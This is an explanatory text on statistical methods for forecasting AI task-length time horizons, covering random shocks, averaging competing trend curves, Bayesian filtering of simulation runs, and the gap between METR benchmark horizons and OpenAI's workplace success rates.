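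The table applies the simple formula to time horizons. It assumes a time horizon of 40 hours on November 20, 2026, an average of 2.7 doublings a year, a σ of 0.7 and three years of data. The third column gives the interval for a trend whose pace is uncertain but constant. The fourth also includes future shocks.

| Target | Central date | 80% interval, constant pace | 80% interval, varying pace |
|---|---|---|---|
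| 167 hours | August 2027 | 3.5 months wide | 8 months wide |
| 2,000 hours | December 2028 | 10 months wide | 15 months wide |
| 250,000 hours | July 2031 | 22 months wide | 28 months wide |

Leaving out the shocks distorts the nearest forecast most, making its interval less than half as wide as it should be. Choosing the wrong curve, by contrast, hardly affects near targets but is the main source of error for distant ones. The estimate of σ is rough because it comes from three numbers on different task suites, and some of the variation is measurement error, which does not accumulate the way shocks do.

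If progress follows a random walk, the forecaster should also start from the latest horizon, because progress has no tendency to return to an old line. If models instead scatter around a fixed line, the forecaster should start from that line, because an unusually strong model is weak evidence about the next one.

David Roodman (2020) built a similar model of accelerating growth for the long-run history of the world economy. In it, the growth rate of world output tends to rise as output rises, but is also subject to random shocks. Without the shocks, output would follow a hyperbola. Fitted to estimates of output since 10,000 BCE, the model gave a median date of about 2047 for output to become infinite. Roodman took this as a sign that growth of this kind is unstable, not as a literal forecast. The world economy has grown more slowly since the 1970s than such a model would predict, so an accelerating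 trend that fits thousands of years can still forecast the next few decades poorly.

On an accelerating trend, a lucky year also makes the following years faster, so most of the variation in arrival dates comes from early shocks. Suppose the first doubling takes four months, each later doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (d = 0.9), and the duration of each doubling varies at random by the same percentage. Starting from 12 hours, the first four doublings take just over a year and account for 60% of the variance in the arrival date for 125 working years, compared with 28% on an exponential trend. A forecaster who expects an accelerating trend should therefore revise a distant forecast sharply after one good or bad year.

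To simulate either kind of noise, the forecaster calculates the horizon month by month instead of using the formula in step 5. For each month, the program looks up the doubling time for the current horizon, then adds the corresponding growth and a random shock. It stops when the horizon reaches the target.

The forecaster still has to decide which variations count as noise. The yearly gains of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.4 doublings could be noise around a steady 2.7, or they could be a trend in which the gain grows by 0.7 doublings each year. The forecast reaches 125 working years in July 2031 if the gain is steady, and in July 2029 if it keeps growing.

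## Combining several curves into one forecast

Simulating each curve separately gives several distributions of arrival dates, but most readers want one. The *AI 2027* simulation produced one by choosing the shape of the trend at random in each run. The result was a mixture, which is a weighted average of the distributions from the individual curves. A mixture's dates depend heavily on the weights. Four defensible sets of weights on the same four curves gave median dates for 125-year tasks ranging from April 2030 to July 2032.

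### Three things to average

In Moss's reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, for example, four curves fitted METR's results almost equally well. On average, the quadratic reaches a 50% horizon of 125 calendar years in December 2029, the power law in June 2030 and the straight line in July 2032. The levelling-off curve almost never reaches that horizon.

A forecaster could average the four curves' horizons at each date. In December 2029, the quadratic gives a horizon of 125 years. Interpolating between Moss's dates gives about 25 years for the power law and about 11 months for the straight line, while the levelling-off curve is still below one month. The average is about 38 years, and the quadratic accounts for more than 80% of it. The averaged curve passes 125 years around April 2030, four months after the quadratic and more than two years before the straight line.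 Averaging horizons therefore gives roughly the quadratic's forecast with a short delay. Averaging their logarithms weakens this effect, but the averaged curve can still pass a target that one of the four never reaches.

The curves' arrival dates can't all be averaged, because the curve that levels off has no arrival date. Leaving that curve out puts the average at the end of 2030, but it also gives the curve zero weight, whatever weight the forecaster meant it to have.

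The average that works is the average of probabilities:

P(target reached by date t) = w₁ × P₁(t) + w₂ × P₂(t) + w₃ × P₃(t) + w₄ × P₄(t)

Each P is the probability given by one curve, and the weights w add up to 1. A curve that never reaches the target time horizon contributes zero at every date, so it can still be included.

The table combines the forecasts for the 125-year target, giving each curve a 25% weight. It approximates each of Moss's distributions with a lognormal that matches the published 95% interval and treats "almost never" as never.

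| Reached by the end of | Quadratic | Power law | Straight line | Levelling-off | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 51% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 2030 | 84% | 66% | under 1% | 0% | 38% |
| 2031 | 96% | 89% | 18% | 0% | 51% |
| 2032 | 99% | 97% | 78% | 0% | 69% |
| 2033 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 0% | 75% |

The mixture's median date is December 2031 if we count the 25% of runs that never reach the target, and the end of 2030 if we leave them out. The overall median falls at the 67th percentile of the runs that do reach the target (50 / 75). In general, if a fraction w of the weight is on never, the overall median falls at percentile 50 / (1 − w) of the runs that reach the target. A weight of 10% on never gives a median of April 2031, and 40% gives August 2032. Above 50%, there is no median date.

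The mixture gives a probability of 18% to 2030, 13% to 2031 and 18% to 2032. Its median is in late 2031, even though 2031 is the least likely of those three years because it falls between the dates favoured by the accelerating curves and those favoured by the straight line. Anyone who plans around the median alone is therefore using a date that none of the four curves favours.

### Setting the weights

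A forecast that weights the curves equally depends on how the forecaster lists them. Moss's list has two accelerating curves, so equal weights give acceleration half of the probability. If the quadratic and the power law count as one family, each family gets a third. Moss also describes a reader who believes in superexponential growth, has no preference between the two accelerating curves and gives each 50%. The table compares the resulting medians, including those for tasks of one calendar month (730 hours).

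| Quadratic / power law / straight line / levelling-off | Median, one calendar month | Median, 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% / 0% / 0% | December 2027 | April 2030 |
| 33% / 33% / 33% / 0% | March 2028 | December 2030 |
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | July 2028 | December 2031 |
| 17% / 17% / 33% / 33% | October 2028 | July 2032 |

Bayesian model averaging promises to take this choice out of the forecaster's hands. It starts with a prior weight for each curve and updates it:

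new weight ∝ prior weight × marginal likelihood

A curve's marginal likelihood is the probability it gives the observed data, averaged over the parameter values the forecaster thought plausible beforehand. If every curve has the same marginal likelihood, it cancels out and the prior weights stay the same. Two forecasters who started with 70% and 20% on acceleration would still have those weights after seeing the data.

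Curves that pass equally close to the points can have different marginal likelihoods, because the marginal likelihood averages over a curve's possible parameter values and so penalises it for those that fit badly. The BIC gives a rough size for the penalty. With 20 models, one extra parameter multiplies a curve's weight by 1/√20, or 0.22, so a quadratic that fits no better than a straight line drops from a weight of 50% to 18%. But the penalty also depends on a prior for how sharply the trend might bend, and it would be almost zero for someone who had expected only a slight bend.

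Stacking, which gave Korenblit's broken line its 64%, ignores prior weights. It chooses the blend that scores best on held-out results:

maximise Σ ln( w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … )

The sum runs over all the results, and each p is the probability a curve gives to a result when fitted without it. Two nearly identical curves share one weight, so adding a near-duplicate to the list doesn't give that shape extra influence. But when the held-out results come from agents already in the data, stacking gives more weight to curves that describe past agents well. Epoch AI instead scored its candidate curves on later data, which is closer to what a forecaster needs, though a handful of new releases is too few to estimate four weights reliably.

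Some analysts turn held-out scores into weights by exponentiating them, which badly exaggerates small differences between curves. Moss's best and worst curves were about six points apart, or about 0.1% per result, but this method would give the best curve about 400 (e⁶) times the weight of the worst.

Most published forecasts use weights chosen by judgement. For their August 2026 forecast, Lifland and colleagues each chose their own weights for their three methods of dating the Automated Coder (coding uplift, revenue and time horizons), then adjusted the results by hand. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the three methods agreed. Halstead thought the combined model's probabilities of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident and cut them to 60% and 80%.

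Halstead had the better argument. All three methods set only the level of capability that an Automated Coder needs, and that level went into the same model of how research progresses, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right.

### A curve missing from the list

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the listed curves is true. As data accumulate, it moves nearly all the weight to whichever curve is closest to the truth, even when that curve is wrong. If horizons grow in jumps as new training methods arrive, averaging four smooth curves this way will eventually put almost all the weight on one of them. Stacking doesn't assume that any listed curve is true, but no set of weights can produce a path outside the range of the listed curves.

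The usual remedy is to reserve some weight for the possibility that none of the curves is right, and to give that possibility a very wide distribution. Halstead's cut from 70% to 60% does this, since it is the same as assuming that one run in seven is worthless and that the milestone never arrives in it. Lifland has made similar corrections. The repaired *AI 2027* model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland forecast 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and in August judged that 2030 looked more accurate. Lifland adjusted the new model less, on the grounds that the group had tested it better.

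### Whether averaging helps

Long-standing evidence supports combining forecasts. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) scored forecasting methods on 100,000 real series from business, economics and other fields, and 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. Economists have also repeatedly found that equal weights produce more accurate forecasts than carefully estimated ones, because a short record gives poor estimates of the weights.

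Combining curves also widens the forecast range, as it should when several curves are plausible. If the three curves that reach the 125-year target each get a third of the weight, the 80% interval for when they reach it is about 3.6 years wide, compared with 1.5 to 2.6 years for the individual curves.

The M4 result carries over only partly. Its yearly forecasts looked at most six years ahead, and the organisers could check them against thousands of series. METR's chart is one series. And the gain from averaging depends on the errors being different. If k forecasts each have error variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

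σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

Averaging four equally accurate forecasts halves the typical error if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 4% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Trend curves fitted to the same horizons share every error in METR's task lengths, so averaging more curves does not reduce the forecast error this causes.

There is also a mathematical objection to averaging. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2010) that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never itself calibrated. (A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.) Suppose one calibrated forecaster has good information and always says 90% or 10%, while another has none and always says 50%, which is also calibrated. Their average is always 70% or 30%. When it is 70%, the event happens 90% of the time, because the uninformed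 forecast has pulled the average towards 50%.

Averaging curves widens the forecast interval, which would count heavily against mixtures if the individual curves were calibrated. For time horizons they probably aren't. The 80% interval that Kwa and colleagues computed from the straight line alone now looks too late at both ends, so some widening is an improvement, but averaging may not widen it by the right amount. Working out the right amount would take a record of past forecasts and outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists such a record among the things the field lacks.

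The remaining objection to a mixture is that it turns opinions into a precise-looking number. A different but equally defensible set of weights moves the "December 2031" forecast by 20 months. The forecast is about as reliable as the argument for the weights, and a forecaster who publishes only the date hides that argument.

### A test in November 2026

In the AI Futures Project's November update, Lifland and colleagues took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (METR had attributed about 80% of a doubling in pace to AI, which on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74.) In the group's August forecast, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November 2026 below 4%.

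To update, the group kept the model and all its parameter distributions and filtered the simulated runs. The procedure is simple:

1. Run the simulation as before, saving the AI-driven speed-up in every month of every run.
2. Discard the runs whose speed-up in November 2026 doesn't match the estimate of 1.7.
3. Read the arrival dates from the runs that are left.

Deleting runs in this way is Bayesian updating, and it changes all the weights automatically. Curves and parameter values that rarely produce a speed-up of 1.7 lose most of their runs. The filtered model's median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, three months after the post.

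The group then added a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which moved the forecast dates later. Going from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November means that the part of the speed-up above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. Most runs that matched only the November figure had been growing faster than that. A filtered forecast therefore depends strongly on which observations the forecaster imposes.

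It also depends on treating 1.7 as exact, although the evidence for that figure is imprecise. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for METR's main estimate of 1.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. With an overall speed-up of 1.4 and the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be 1.3. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

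A gentler filter weights each run by how closely its speed-up matches 1.7, instead of keeping or deleting it. If the forecaster thinks that figure could easily be off by a quarter in either direction, a run with a speed-up of 1.3 gets 56% of the weight of a run at 1.7. Since the August model produced few runs near 1.7, much of the weight would go to runs with smaller speed-ups, and the median date would probably be later than February 2027.

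A deeper weakness of filtering is that it assumes the model is right, even when something happens that the model gave only a 4% chance. Fewer than 400 of every 10,000 runs had a speed-up that large, and they came from a tail of the distribution that nobody had much reason to check. Suppose a forecaster had given the model an 80% chance of being right, and thought a speed-up this large had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. After the observation, the relative weights are 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 for the model being right and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for it being wrong. The probability that the model is right falls to about 35%, and the other 65% goes to an alternative with no forecast date.

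Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no strong conclusion. They also compared it with simpler extrapolations. Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste (its judgement about which experiments to run) gave July or September 2027. An exponential trend in staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gave late 2027. METR's report was the largest single influence on the team's own forecasts, so much of their agreement on 2027 comes from one set of evidence about one company.

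### Benchmark horizons and workplace horizons

No weighting of trend curves covers the difference between METR's tasks and real work, because every curve on the list runs through the same METR horizons. On November 18, 2026, a new source of evidence appeared in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the figures for work done without human intervention:

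| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Two points determine a logistic success curve, so these figures give a rough workplace horizon. If we place each band at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is one doubling every five months, not far from the pace on METR's suite. The October horizon is about an eighteenth of the 40 hours reported for METR's updated suite.

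The 80% horizon looks worse still, growing only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October on the same curves. These figures are extrapolations, since OpenAI's shortest band here starts at two hours, but Naam reaches a similar figure by another route. Naam uses general benchmark scores to reconstruct an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier on September 1, and puts it at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That implies 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, whose data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The ratios of 33 and 41 that Naam also reports are fairer, because they compare each company's figure with the benchmark estimate for the same model.

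The gap has at least two innocent explanations. One is that OpenAI and METR base their figures on different people's time. OpenAI estimated how long a person would need, and its researchers know their own code. METR times newcomers, who can need 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. The upper end of that range would account for the 18-fold gap at 50% success, but not the larger gap at 80%.

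The other is which tasks researchers delegate. EconoTimes reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, raising the share of monitoring from 20% to 40% would lift the average success rate from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that changes in what people delegate may explain part of the rise. They could also hide progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve.

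The gap between the workplace horizon and the horizon on METR's suite affects a forecast more than most of the choices among curves. Starting from 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026, the workplace horizon needs 6.2 doublings to reach a working month. At five months each, that takes until May 2029. The straight line through METR's suite, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, reaches a working month in July 2027, which is 22 months earlier. By comparison, the earliest and latest medians for month-long tasks in the weighting table above are 10 months apart. The workplace date is a weak forecast because it rests on four percentages from one company, but figures like these are the right starting point for predicting when agents will do a month of a researcher's work.

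### What an honest forecast reports

Sarma and colleagues call for outsiders to test influential forecasting models, for open sensitivity analyses and for systematic comparison of predictions with outcomes. None of that is possible unless the forecaster publishes enough to work with. For a time-horizon forecast, that means:

- The target in hours, the success rate, and whose hours they are.
- The starting horizon with its interval, date and task suite, and whether the forecaster started from the latest model or from the trend line.
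- Every curve tried, including the rejected ones, with a separate median and interval for each. Readers who disagree with the weights can then make their own mixture.
- The weights, who chose them and why, and the median under at least one other reasonable set.
- The probability that the target never arrives or arrives after the cut-off date, and a median that counts those runs.
- Any adjustment made by hand, with the figure before and after. Halstead's cut from 70% to 60% is a good model.
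- The weight held back for the possibility that every curve is wrong.
- What the same method would have forecast a year earlier, next to what happened.
- A separate date for real work, or a plain statement that the forecast covers only tasks like those in the suite.
- A prediction that will soon come due, such as the frontier horizon in six months, and the result that would make the forecaster change the weights.
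- The reasons for each revision, with new data and new methods kept apart. In its April 2026 update the AI Futures Project switched to a new version of METR's suite, added newly measured models and revised its estimate of the present pace, all at once. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year, and a reader who sees only the two dates can't tell how much of that came from the models getting better.
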